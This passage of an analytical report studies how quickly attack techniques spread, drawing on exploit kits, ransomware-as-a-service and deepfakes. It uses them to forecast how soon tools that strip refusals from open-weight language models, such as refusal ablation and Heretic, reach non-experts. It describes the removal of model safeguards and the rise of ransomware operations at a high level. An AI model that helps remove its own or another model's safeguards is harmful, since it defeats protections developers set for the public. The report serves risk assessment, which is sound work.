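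Faster updates would have hurt kits as well, because exploits stop working once the flaws they use are fixed. A new seller could take over an arrested seller's customers but would still need working exploits. Kenna Security found that organisations took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, compared with about 900 days for Linux and SAP software. It attributed the faster fixes partly to automatic updates. Its data start in 2017, so they are consistent with faster updates contributing to the kits' decline but don't prove it.

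### Why the published timings disagree

*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, or about 4 percent. For those flaws, the code took a median of two days to appear, which is hard to reconcile with the delays of 75 and 294 days. The mean was much longer, at 91 days, because some exploits took far longer than the median. Assuming that few exploits came out before the flaw itself was public, the slower half must have taken about 180 days on average. For the other 96 percent of flaws, no public code appeared during the study.

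The two-day median therefore applies only to the few flaws that someone thought worth writing code for. Public code can also simply demonstrate that a program crashes, whereas Allodi counted products that a criminal might buy.

The same kind of selection produces an odd result in Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* (October 2025), which found that exploits reached major exploit frameworks, such as Metasploit, sooner on average than demonstration code appeared. Tenable attributes this to far fewer flaws ever reaching the frameworks. Developers apparently package the most attractive flaws right away and never package most of the others.

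The most dramatic figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how soon attackers exploit new flaws. Its *Independent Reproducibility Guide* puts the median time from a flaw's publication to the first confirmed attack at 771 days for flaws numbered in 2018, 68 days for 2021, 5.3 days for 2023, and zero for 2025 and 2026. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, cites these figures to argue that manufacturers can no longer fix flaws before attackers use them.

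| Source | What ends the delay | Number counted | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder and colleagues | Public exploit code | 3,164 | 2 days |
| Allodi, standalone products | First sale in one market | 29 | 75 days |
| Allodi, kits | First sale in one market | 25 | 294 days |
| Zero Day Clock, 2018 flaws | First confirmed attack | 273 | 771 days |
| Zero Day Clock, 2025 flaws | First confirmed attack | 483 | 0 days |

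Much of the Clock's decline would have appeared even if attackers had not become any faster, because recent flaws have not had time to be exploited late. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 100 of each year's flaws: 40 within a week, 20 more within the first year and 40 after that. Someone who looks back after eight years sees all 100, and the median delay is between a week and a year. Someone who looks back after one year sees only the first 60, and the median delay is less than a week.

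The effect on the Clock is large. Its most recent audit was on 11 May 2026, when a flaw published on 1 January 2025 had been public for 495 days. No flaw published in 2025 could therefore have shown a delay of 771 days, however slow attackers were. The figure for 2026 is even weaker because it rests on 44 flaws, none public for much more than four months.

The older delays, by contrast, can come out too long. One of the Clock's main sources is a list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The Clock uses the date a flaw was added to the list as evidence of when attackers used it, but the list began only in November 2021. If attackers exploited a flaw in 2018 and CISA listed it three years later, the delay can come out as three years instead of a few weeks. The Clock's maintainers try to correct for this with dates from a database of exploit code, but that works only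 where the code's date is earlier than the CISA listing.

Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, also objects that almost nobody was tracking exploitation in 2018. He works on a competing commercial database, so he has relevant experience but also a reason to be critical. For 2024, his database listed 89 flaws that attackers used before disclosure, while the Clock listed 320. He also found that the site defined the period it measures in two ways, one ending at the first attack and the other at the first available exploit. The Clock's earlier description of its method used the second definition and counted demonstration code posted on GitHub.

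Even so, delays have probably become shorter. By the Clock's percentages, about 52 of the 2018 flaws were attacked on or before the day of publication, compared with about 261 of the 2025 flaws. Attacks that early appear in the data immediately, so the missing late exploits cannot explain the increase, although better tracking could explain some of it. Allodi's trend also suggests shorter delays, and his recent years are not missing their slow cases because he grouped exploits by the year they went on sale. Google's threat researchers, whose figures StackHawk (2026) cites, give a more moderate picture. Of the flaws that attackers first used after disclosure, 56 percent were attacked within a month of the patch, and the rest took longer.

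AI is another reason to expect shorter delays now than in most of these data. Mayoral-Vilches describes an April 2024 experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of 15 known flaws when given their published descriptions, and 7 percent without them. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4.

### Did packaging lead to more attacks?

Kenna Security found that about a third of the flaws that attackers exploited had public exploit code. These flaws drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest and affected six times as many organisations. Among flaws that let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely, those with public code drew nearly 30 times as much activity as those without it.

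Flaws with public exploit code were also more likely to be attacked at all. Kenna Security's percentages imply that attackers exploited about 20 percent of the flaws with public code and 2.6 percent of those without it. But about 80 percent of the flaws with public code had no recorded attacks, so publishing an exploit was not enough to make criminals use it.

Selection could explain a large part of the 15-fold difference, which the report presents as compelling evidence that releasing code helps attackers. A flaw that gives full control of a popular program attracts both researchers, who want to show that they can exploit it, and criminals, who want to use it, so it would have drawn more attacks than an obscure flaw even if nobody had published code. Comparing only remotely exploitable flaws is fairer, but those flaws still differ in how many machines have them and how easy they are to exploit.

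Attacks can also lead to public code. Moore said that his team usually made its browser exploits from samples found in real attacks. Public code may also make attacks easier to notice, because security companies can use it to write detection signatures. So the 15-fold difference is good evidence that public code predicts attacks, but it is a poor estimate of how many attacks the code causes.

Other studies are inconclusive. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier research in which premature disclosure did not seem to increase the number of attacks. In the Russian market, exploits from cheaper packages were more likely to appear in mass attacks, as one would expect if packaging worked by lowering the price. However, Allodi says he cannot show causation. A study that tracked attacks on each flaw before and after its exploit reached a tool would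 be stronger evidence than any of these.

Packaging probably increased the number of attacks, but nobody has measured the increase well. The main reason to think so is that someone who pays $50 to rent exploits for an hour would probably not have written their own. Without a kit, though, some of these customers would have spread their malware in other ways, such as by email attachment.

### Why attackers keep using old exploits

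Attacks are concentrated on very few flaws. Allodi (2015), in *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, studied 75.7 million attacks on 374 flaws, recorded by the security company Symantec between 2009 and 2012. The most attacked 5 percent of flaws accounted for 91 percent of attacks on Windows and 94 percent on office software, and the top 10 percent accounted for 91 percent on browsers. Attacks on plug-ins, the favourite target of exploit kits, were less concentrated. The top 10 percent of plug-in flaws accounted for only 31 percent of attacks, perhaps because people updated plug-ins so rarely that old flaws stayed useful. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) found that most of 473 exploited flaws from 2019 were never exploited widely.

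This is evidence against a literal reading of HD Moore's Law. Metasploit had 5.6 times as many exploits in December 2012 as in March 2007, but casual attackers are unlikely to have become 5.6 times as powerful. Most of the added exploits were probably for flaws that hardly anyone attacked, and many of the older ones probably stopped working as people updated their software. Casual attackers gain most when a tool adds one of the few exploits that work on a great many machines. Corman was right that casual attackers depend on what others package, but the number of exploits in Metasploit is a poor measure of what they can do.

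Allodi's explanation for the concentration is the "work-averse attacker", who doesn't bother with a new exploit while the old one still works well enough. Allodi and colleagues later turned the idea into a mathematical model. If N machines are potential targets and a fraction θ of them have the flaw, the number still open to attack after time t is

N × θ × e^(−λt),

where λ is the rate at which owners fix their machines. Adding a new exploit has a large upfront cost, so it pays only when it opens up enough additional machines to cover that cost.

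Suppose an exploit works on 400,000 of a million machines. In the first week, a second exploit for the same program would mostly reach machines the attacker can already get into, so buying it would waste money. If owners fix 90 percent of those machines in six months, only 40,000 remain vulnerable, and a new exploit starts to look worthwhile. Research cited in the paper suggests that patching can take even longer.

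The model predicts that mass attackers will use one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Allodi and colleagues found support for all three predictions in two million attack signatures recorded by Symantec. The model does not cover spies or other attackers who pick a particular victim and may be willing to pay for a new exploit.

Work aversion may explain the 294 days better than technical difficulty does. Sellers had little reason to add a new exploit to a kit while customers were getting enough infections from the old ones. Weak demand probably delayed Heretic too. AI models that write exploits are likely to shorten the delay for exploits by reducing the upfront work.

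## What did ransomware-as-a-service change, and what skill did it still require?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a computer or encrypts its files so that attackers can demand payment to undo the damage. In ransomware-as-a-service, developers supply the software and infrastructure to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds. Exploit kits went from cheap downloads to rented services in about four years, but the first reported ransomware services appeared 20 years after a method for ransomware was published. A shortage of programmers probably did not cause that delay. Affiliates have found it much easier to join a service than to make money from it.

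### Twenty years from paper to service

The AIDS Trojan, usually considered the first ransomware, appeared in 1989. It scrambled the names of a victim's files and demanded a ransom to restore them, but anyone who examined the program could find the key. Two cryptography researchers solved this problem in a 1996 conference paper, which Young and Yung (2017) revisit in *Cryptovirology*. Their design uses a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt, and the malware contains only the public key. It encrypts the files on each machine with a new random key, encrypts that key with the public key, and erases the unencrypted copy of that key. A victim who pays sends the encrypted key to the attacker, who decrypts it and sends it back. Victims therefore can't recover their files by examining the malware's code or by using another victim's key.

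Ransomware still works in much the same way, but few people took the idea seriously at the time. Some told Young and Yung that a criminal would gain no more from the attack than from wiping the disk. Others said no victim would ever pay. When they published a book on the subject in 2004, a computer virus expert wrote that the book was of "little practical use" to people seriously studying malware.

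Most histories treat CryptoLocker as the first big commercial success for encrypting ransomware. It spread by email in 2013 and demanded $400 in Bitcoin, according to SpiderOak's *The History of Ransomware*. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) dates the first reports of ransomware-as-a-service to 2016 and its wide use to 2019. Locky, one of the biggest strains of 2016 and 2017, was one of the earliest such services, possibly the first. GandCrab recruited affiliates in 2018, and REvil succeeded it in 2019. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* (Gray, Manatova and colleagues) records that LockBit's software first appeared in September 2019 and that the gang was advertising on Russian crime forums by January 2020.

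| Starting point | Years to the first reported services (2016) | Years to wide use (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| First attack: AIDS Trojan, 1989 | 27 | 30 |
| Published method: Young and Yung, 1996 | 20 | 23 |
| First big commercial success: CryptoLocker, 2013 | 3 | 6 |

These dates are approximate. Oosthoek and colleagues' own revenue chart includes early service groups from 2015, which would take a year off the middle column. CryptoLocker is a debatable starting point because Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* describes 2007 to 2010 as golden years for "blockers", which locked people out of their computers without encrypting their files. Counting from 2007 would lengthen the three years to nine.

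### What ended the wait?

Code was not the main obstacle. The method was public, and Oosthoek and colleagues note that early ransomware operators often copied and modified source code that others had leaked or shared. In September 2022 someone leaked LockBit's builder, the program that generates its ransomware, and people outside the gang began using it for free. LockBit nevertheless went on recruiting, and more than two years later newcomers were still paying to join. Those who stayed gave up about a fifth of each ransom. They were presumably paying for the rest of the service, including a website for publishing stolen data, a system for negotiating and a name that victims recognised. But LockBit also kept updating its software, so they may have been paying partly for newer code.

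Getting paid was a bigger problem. Young and Yung's 1996 paper proposed demanding electronic money, which according to Kaspersky did not yet exist. Reveton, which spread in 2012, locked the computer, accused its owner of a crime and demanded a fine, which in the American version was $200 on a prepaid card. Such cards are only practical for small sums. The $11 million that the meat company JBS paid REvil in June 2021 would have required 55,000 cards at $200 each.

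Bitcoin let victims send any amount to an attacker abroad, and nobody could reverse the payment. It also let one user create any number of receiving addresses, which *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018) identifies as useful to criminals. The Locky ransomware gave each new victim a separate address, which was unusual at the time. Separate addresses matter more to a service than to a lone criminal, because a service must track many victims and divide the money among people who don't trust each other.

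Criminals also needed a way to turn bitcoins into ordinary money. Oosthoek and colleagues cite French court documents that identify Locky's developer as the owner of BTC-e, a fraudulent exchange. Owning an exchange would have made it easy to handle thousands of addresses without raising alarms. The link is uncertain, because a Paris court convicted the man of money laundering in 2020 but cleared him of the ransomware charges.

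Payment methods cannot explain the whole delay. Bitcoin had existed for four years before CryptoLocker, and prepaid cards for longer, so criminals could have combined strong encryption with small ransoms sooner. Computers also became easier to reach over the same period. Young and Yung point out that around 1995 a typical home computer was offline most of the time. By 2010 criminals could rent an exploit kit to infect large numbers of machines. Young and Yung also describe how, in 2016 and 2017, attacks led to news coverage that attracted more criminals. That would help explain why ransomware services followed CryptoLocker so quickly, because once one gang had visibly made money, others no longer had to guess whether victims would pay.

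Access brokers, who break into networks and sell access to them, came too late to explain the first ransomware services. Early ransomware mostly arrived in mass emails and usually hit a single device, so its operators had little need for brokers. Brokers better explain the growth after 2019, when services turned to whole companies. Another important change came in November 2019, when a gang called Maze introduced a website where it threatened to publish victims' data, which gave even companies with good backups a reason to pay.

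The history therefore fits the idea that the scarcest input sets the delay, and suggests that this input was a way to collect money rather than technical skill. But in hindsight, whatever arrived last can easily look like the missing input, and we cannot separate the effect of Bitcoin from that of internet access, rented infrastructure or a well-publicised success using a single history.

### Who does what

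The operator writes the ransomware, runs the website and negotiation system, and controls the decryption keys. The affiliate breaks into a victim's network, deploys the ransomware and usually negotiates the ransom. The affiliate typically keeps 80 percent of the ransom, and the operator gets the rest. An affiliate can skip the break-in by buying access from a broker, but *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the Conti gang, notes that the affiliate still has to gain higher privileges and move through the network.

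In most ransomware services, victims pay the operator, and affiliates have to trust it to pass on their share. LockBit let affiliates collect the money, but withheld the decryption tool until they had paid its commission. Sophos' *LockBit in action* credits this hands-off approach with making LockBit the most prolific ransomware operation. In February 2024, officials quoted in The Record's *Police plan week of LockBit revelations after capturing 'unprecedented' intelligence* put LockBit's share of all ransomware attacks at 25 percent.

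Ransomware-as-a-service groups earned far more than groups that wrote and spread their own ransomware. Oosthoek and colleagues traced 13,497 payments, worth $101 million, to 87 groups. The 16 services received $95.7 million, an average of about $6 million each, while the other 71 groups received $5.5 million, or about $77,000 each. Much of this difference comes from the choice of victims, since the services that earned most were active from about 2020 and extorted large companies. The data were also unusually complete for NetWalker, the top earner.

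Oosthoek and colleagues conclude that ransomware-as-a-service gave less skilled criminals access to techniques that had been reserved for experts, and they cite a leaked Conti manual written to help novices break into company networks. The manual is also evidence that the software left much of the work to the people using it. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of a typical attack. The intruder gets into the network, takes over more powerful accounts, disables security software, deletes backup copies, works out where the valuable files are, spreads to other machines, copies data out and finally encrypts the files. LockBit supplied the encryption program and a tool for copying data, and could automate some of the spreading, but the affiliate had to do the rest without being noticed.

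Negotiating a ransom took a different kind of skill. LockBit affiliates searched stolen files for bank statements and insurance contracts to find out how much a victim could afford. They also had to decide when to offer a discount and persuade the victim that they would keep their word.

### What became of LockBit's affiliates

In February 2024 an international police operation called Cronos, led by the UK's National Crime Agency, took control of LockBit's systems and obtained records on 194 affiliates. The agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, published that May, reported that 148 of them had built an attack, meaning that they had used LockBit's software to prepare ransomware, and that 119 had negotiated with victims. Thirty-nine of those 119 appeared never to have received a ransom. Another 75 affiliates never negotiated, so up to 114, or 59 percent of the total, had paid thousands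 to join and earned nothing.

Forty-six affiliates never built an attack, 29 built one but never reached a negotiation, and 39 negotiated but collected nothing. Some had probably joined too recently to have been paid, so the eventual failure rate may have been lower than 59 percent. But LockBit's affiliates had enough money and commitment to pay a large fee, and would-be criminals without those would probably have done worse.

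LockBit later tried letting in almost anyone. In December 2024 it opened a "lite" version of its control panel with automatic registration for $777. According to the security company Searchlight Cyber, LockBit's leader said newcomers could start work within five minutes and would get a better panel if they proved themselves. In May 2025 a hacker leaked the lite panel's database, which covers a little over four months and lists 75 users, 62 of them labelled "newbie".

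| Stage reached | Affiliates up to February 2024 | Lite panel, December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | 194 | 75 |
| Built an attack | 148 (76%) | 54 (72%) |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 (61%) | 35 (47%) |
| Received a ransom | About 80 (41%) | 10 (13%) |

The newcomers using the lite panel were about as likely as the earlier affiliates to build an attack, so they could evidently operate the software. But they were much less likely to get a victim to pay. Among those who negotiated, 29 percent of the newcomers eventually received a ransom, compared with about two thirds of the earlier affiliates.

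Inexperience is only one possible reason. The lite panel's users had four months, while the police data on the earlier group's attacks cover 20 months. LockBit's reputation had suffered, its best affiliates may have been using the full panel, and at least one of the 75 accounts belonged to an administrator.

A comparison within the lite panel avoids some of these problems. Trellix's *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak* names the five users LockBit had labelled "verified" and, separately, the ten who received ransoms. All five verified users are among the ten, so at most five of the other 70 were paid. This looks like strong evidence that experience mattered, though LockBit may have verified some users because they had already brought in money.

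Earnings were also very uneven. The leak shows 18 ransom payments totalling about $2.3 million, and one of them accounted for about $2 million. A single affiliate, who specialised in Taiwan and made fairly modest demands, obtained about eight of the 18.

LockBit's registration fee seems to have put off many people. Castaño and colleagues found that LockBit had generated 2,338 Bitcoin addresses for registration payments, but only 12 had received any money. Some applicants may have paid in another currency, and many of those who never paid were probably researchers or just curious.

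### What the police achieved

Operation Cronos did lasting damage to LockBit. Police seized 34 servers and arrested two affiliates, and the National Crime Agency obtained the source code of LockBit's platform. In May 2024 the UK, the US and Australia named and sanctioned the gang's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev. By then the number of active affiliates had fallen to 69, and LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73 percent. The remaining attackers appeared less skilled. According to research cited by Castaño and colleagues, the gang's revenue fell by almost 80 percent.

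Gray and colleagues estimate a payment rate of 54 percent for victims LockBit compromised before the police operation and 11.5 percent for those in the 2025 leak. The second figure matches 18 payments divided by the 156 companies for which affiliates had built ransomware, and some of those attacks may never have gone ahead. Counting only the 103 victims that Trellix found had negotiated would put the rate at about 17 percent. The rate still fell steeply, but police action was not the only cause. The lite panel had let in many novices, and victims of other gangs were also becoming less willing to pay.

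LockBit never fully recovered. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* reported signs of a comeback. But Davison (2026), citing Check Point's latest figures in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*, reports that the gang published fewer victims in each quarter of 2026 and had dropped out of the ten most active groups by the third quarter.

Ransomware as a whole did not shrink with it, because affiliates can take their skills elsewhere. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) notes that they may move freely between groups. When another service, RansomHub, closed in spring 2025, one of its affiliates told a victim mid-negotiation that he had moved to LockBit and brought the stolen data with him. Taking down a service removes its infrastructure and reputation, which are hard to rebuild, but leaves the people who know how to break into networks.

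Police have also targeted suppliers that many gangs share. In May 2025, several countries arrested leading figures behind malware used to prepare ransomware attacks, and the US and European governments have sanctioned or indicted people who run hosting services for criminals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* quotes the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis as saying that such action can disrupt many groups at once. This makes sense if infrastructure is scarcer than code, but attacks kept rising through 2025 and 2026, so any overall effect has been limited.

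### More gangs, fewer paying victims

In the third quarter of 2026, Check Point counted 2,830 victims named by ransomware groups, the most it had recorded in any quarter. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that Comparitech, which counts separately, found 2,627 claimed attacks, also a record. The number of active groups rose from 91 to 117 in one quarter, and 42 of them had never claimed a victim before. The ten largest groups' share of victims fell from 71 percent at the start of the year to 49 percent by the third quarter.

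Ransomware payments have not kept pace with attacks. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports Chainalysis's finding that claimed attacks rose by 50 percent that year, but only 28 percent of victims paid, the lowest share on record. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments, 8 percent below its current total of $892 million for 2024. However, its first figure for 2024 was $813 million, which grew as the company identified more payments, so total payments were probably about level.

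Counts of claimed attacks can also rise simply because fewer victims are paying, since gangs mostly publish the names of victims who refuse. If gangs attack 100 companies and the number that pay falls from 50 to 28, the number of names published rises from about 50 to about 72, a 44 percent increase with no additional attacks. Some gangs also inflate their lists, as LockBit did when it reposted old victims after the police operation. The number of attacks has probably risen, but by less than the published totals have.

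The growth in small gangs may be reducing payments. Victims pay because they expect a working decryption tool, and Check Point Research argues that large services have a commercial reason to provide one, while groups that may not last long do not. Chainalysis reports that many of the newer groups use badly made ransomware that victims can undo without paying. It also attributes the fall in payments partly to better preparation by companies and pressure from regulators. If Check Point is right, breaking up the large services helped reduce payments even though it did not reduce the number of attacks.

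The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures that Chainalysis cites from the company Darkweb IQ. Brokers who sell this access received about $14 million in 2025, less than 2 percent of what victims paid in ransoms. Darkweb IQ describes the market as oversupplied with access that is cheap but hard to use, which suggests that people who can turn access into a ransom are now scarcer than the access.

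Some gangs have stopped using ransomware. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), based on cases the company handled, describes groups that steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything. One of their methods is to email and phone senior partners at law firms and trick them into giving access to their laptops. These groups don't need the software that ransomware services supply, but they have to be convincing on the phone. Nearly 80 percent of the cases involving only stolen data ended without a payment.

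## What delay do these histories predict for the next modification technique?

The next technique for removing refusals will probably reach non-experts sooner than refusal ablation did, quite possibly within three months of publication. Refusal ablation took 17 months, but for most of that time there was no general tool to add it to and not much demand for one. Heretic is now such a tool, and its developers can add new methods to it. The delays in the other histories range from a few hours to 20 years, so any forecast depends on which of them the next technique resembles.

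### The cases side by side

Face-swap software is a second case from AI. Deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's, first appeared on Reddit in 2017, according to *Active Fake* (2024). The Reddit user behind them published the neural network, and *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) reports that online communities began improving on it after the press covered the story. Open-source code was also available in 2017. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) dates FakeApp, a packaged program, to 2018.

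Zao, a Chinese phone app that swapped faces using photos people uploaded, is harder to date. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* says it was created in 2018, but the press coverage cited in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023) is from 2019. Both dates may be right, since companies often work on an app for a while before launching it, but 2019 is the better estimate of when the public could use it.

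| Case | Start event | Packaged-tool event | Interval | What probably set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal ablation | Paper, June 2024 | First wide use of Heretic, November 2025 | 17 months | Weak demand, because people could download ready-made copies |
| Face-swap program | Reddit posts, 2017 | FakeApp, 2018 | Under 2 years, probably months | Strong demand and shared code |
| Face-swap phone app | Reddit posts, 2017 | Zao, 2019 | About 2 years | A company willing to run it for the public |
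| Exploits in Metasploit | Publication of an exploit | Its addition to Metasploit | Hours at the fastest, never for most | How useful the exploit was |
| Exploits in kits | Publication of a flaw | First sale in a kit | Median 294 days | Older exploits still worked |
| Ransomware-as-a-service | Paper, 1996 | First reported services, 2016 | 20 years | Collecting the money |

Face-swapping went through much the same stages as refusal removal, from code to a packaged program to a service that needed no special hardware. It probably reached the packaged program faster because each user wanted a particular face in a particular video and had to run the software to get it, whereas one modified model serves everyone who downloads it. This supports the idea that weak demand, not technical difficulty, delayed a one-command tool for refusal ablation, though two cases are too few to establish this.

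### Which start date to use

Moving the start date changes some of these intervals by a factor of five or more. Ransomware services appeared 20 years after the 1996 paper but three years after CryptoLocker, the first big commercial success. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* traces partly automated face-swapping to between 2004 and 2008, so Zao came out two years after the Reddit posts but up to 15 years after the first such systems. For refusal ablation, the choice between the paper and the online post that preceded it matters less, since Heretic came out 17 months after the first and 19 months after the second. For refusal removal by any method, the count could start in April 2023, when models modified by further training began to spread steadily, which makes the interval 31 months.

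The most useful start date for a forecast is the day when a method worked on systems that people used and users had everything else they needed. The 1996 paper is therefore too early, because criminals then had no good way to collect a ransom, and the face-swapping systems of 2004 are also too early. The remaining intervals are much closer in length: up to two years for face-swapping, about a year and a half for refusal ablation and three years for ransomware services.

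A weakness of this rule is that it uses hindsight to exclude the longest delays, since people usually learn which input was missing only after it arrives. This is less of a problem for refusal removal, because the other inputs already exist. Websites host the modified models, programs run them on home computers, and thousands of people use both. If the next technique lacks an input, that input will more likely be a reason for people to use it.

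### How far the comparison with exploits holds

An exploit targets one flaw and stops working on each machine once the owner fixes that flaw, so its price can fall as it ages. Across the 39 standalone exploits in Allodi's data, the price was about 20 percent lower for each doubling of an exploit's age. Most of that drop came from only five Java exploits, whose prices were about 60 percent lower for each doubling. Microsoft and Adobe exploits held their value much better, probably because people were slow to update that software. Sellers also had to keep adding new exploits, and the median gap between those for the same company's software was 175 days.

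A modification method, by contrast, works on many models, and nobody can patch the copies that people have already downloaded. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used the program to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The figures, reported by The Irish Times, are his own, but even much lower ones would mean that the program was widely used. Someone who packages a modification method can expect it to stay useful longer than an exploit, which is a reason to expect a shorter method delay.

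The same permanence can also lengthen the delay. In the exploit research, attackers ignored new exploits while the old ones still reached enough machines. A modified model never stops working, so its users don't need a new technique until a better model comes out that the old tool can't modify. Better models come out often. Open-weight models have historically narrowed the gap with the leading closed ones within six to 12 months, according to the Financial Times, so a modified model from two years ago is a poor substitute for a current one. Demand for a new technique will therefore probably stay weak until the old tool fails on a popular release, then rise quickly.

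Refusal removal also happens mostly in the open. Weidmann gives newspaper interviews under his own name, and his program is free. GitHub, which hosts it, told the Financial Times that it bans content directly supporting unlawful attacks but not source code that could be used to develop malware, since it considers such code educational. The developer of a new removal tool therefore doesn't need a way to collect ransoms, a reputation on a criminal forum or a hiding place from the police, so ransomware's 20 years are a poor guide to the next delay. Metasploit is a much better one, because it was also a free program that volunteers improved in public, and once it existed they could add a new exploit without building anything else.

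Heretic has already adopted a new method in this way. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, notes that the developer of Heretic's current default method presented it in a proposed change to Heretic's code. Nobody had published an independent evaluation of the method before Young's, in November 2026. Heretic's GitHub page dates from September 2025, so the method went from proposal to default in under 14 months, and anyone who could install the proposed version had it sooner. Usually the research paper comes before the tool. When a method is first released in a tool, as this one was, there is hardly any method delay.

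### What could slow it down

The largest open-weight models need hardware that few people own. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory to run, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The larger gpt-oss model needs 80 gigabytes. But these requirements mainly hinder people who want to run the model at home, because whoever modifies it can rent the machines for a short time.

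Hardware is a weaker obstacle for mid-sized models than one might expect. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist equipment.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of release decisions that distinguishes having weights from being able to use them. In this model, each group can use the capability after a release once it finds an adequate substitute elsewhere or gets the released model running, whichever comes first. GLM-5.3's memory requirement therefore protects against a home user only if no smaller modified model is good enough for what that person wants to do. A small model is probably good enough for writing scam messages, but it may not be for finding new flaws in software, which is the ability that worried Z.ai.

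New model designs can also break old tools. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder. Depending on the pair and the method, the refusal rate left after modification ranged from 26 percentage points lower in the newer model to 37 points higher. Young allowed each attempt only a limited search, so these figures describe an ordinary run of the tool, and a determined person might remove more refusals. A developer might get some extra time from a new design but can't count on it. Safeguards built specifically to resist modification might do better, and could in principle start the delay over.

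### How much protection a release gets

Take a person who can run a simple tool but can't program, and who has no access to copies that other people have modified. The protection a model gets against this person is

max(0, T − R) + m,

where T is the date when an easy tool appears, R is the model's release date and m is the model delay. The first term is the time left before the tool arrives, or zero if it already exists.

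For a tool released in November 2025, the delay for a model released in June 2024 is up to 17 months plus its model delay. For a model released in December 2025, it is only the model delay. If a new model's design stops the tool from working, T becomes the date of the next tool that works on that model.

The 17-month delay largely disappears for anyone who can download a ready-made modified copy, because they only have to wait for someone to release the first one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 reasoning model and several smaller versions on 20 January 2025, and a hosting company's catalogue dates a modified copy of one of the smaller versions to 22 January. Under the formula, people who couldn't program would have had to wait more than nine months for Heretic.

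The first term still matters for models that experts ignored, and many models fall into this group. 10a Labs could trace most modified models of Western origin to a specific starting model, and 84 percent of those came from three families, made by Meta, Google and Mistral. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 80 percent of those of Chinese origin. Before Heretic, a less popular model might have gone unmodified for months because no expert had got round to it. Heretic probably made the most difference to such models. But they tend to be unpopular because something better is available, so losing that delay matters less than you might expect from the 17 months.

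### How long until someone goes first?

10a Labs counted roughly 640 accounts that had published a modified model before Heretic came into use. Suppose each account has a 1 percent chance per week (an invented figure) of modifying and publishing a particular new model, independently of the others. The group would then produce about 6.4 modified copies in a week, and the expected wait for the first would be 7 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.1 days. The chance that a week passes without one would be 0.99^640, or about 1 in 620.

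Adding makers beyond 640 shortens the expected wait only slightly, from about 26 hours to 16 with the 1,055 accounts that 10a Labs counted after Heretic's arrival. With only ten makers, the wait would be about ten weeks, so most of the protection that scarce expertise gave was lost long before the number of makers reached 640.

The invented 1 percent is too high for most models. Before Heretic, makers published about 89 original modified models a month, or roughly 20 a week, across all models. A model would have to be the most talked-about release of the year to attract 6.4 of those 20. A more ordinary model might attract 5 percent of all output, or one copy a week, which gives an expected wait of about seven days. At Heretic-era rates, that wait would be about two days. For a model that attracts 1 percent, the wait would be about five weeks at the earlier rate and nine days at the Heretic-era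 rate. These estimates spread the work evenly over time, but makers tend to choose newly released models, so the real waits are probably shorter.

The assumption that makers act independently is the weaker one, because the same things stop or attract all of them at once. A new design that breaks the tool breaks it for everyone, and most hobbyists will give up on a model that is too large for home equipment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance that the usual tools fail on a new model and that somebody then needs 60 days to fix them. The median wait rises only from about 18 hours to 26, but the average rises from 1.1 days to 13, and the chance that no copy exists after a week rises from 1 in 620 to about 1 in 5.

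A developer should therefore plan for a delay of a day or two, though a much longer one is quite possible. The longer delay would come from an obstacle that all makers share, so adding hundreds more who depend on the same tool would not shorten it.

Makers also vary widely in output. Of those 10a Labs counted, 61 percent had published only one model, while 22 accounts had produced 31 percent of the originals. If only those 22 mattered and each had a 1 percent weekly chance, the first copy would take about a month. In practice, the most active accounts try to modify far more than one in a hundred new models. At a 20 percent weekly chance each, which is also a guess, the first copy would take about a day and a half. The delay therefore depends more on whether a few people modify nearly every new model than on the total number of makers.

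### Measured model delays

Nobody seems to have systematically measured how soon modified copies follow a model's release, but four major releases from 2025 and 2026 have usable dates. The modified copy of DeepSeek appeared two days after the original, when makers still had to work with scripts. That delay fits the calculation for a very popular model reasonably well.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. In mid-August, VentureBeat reported that Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, had published a version that gave less constrained answers. Morris was trying to return the model to its state before OpenAI taught it to reason and refuse, so his version lost the refusals along with the reasoning. Other people may well have published a more conventional modified copy earlier.

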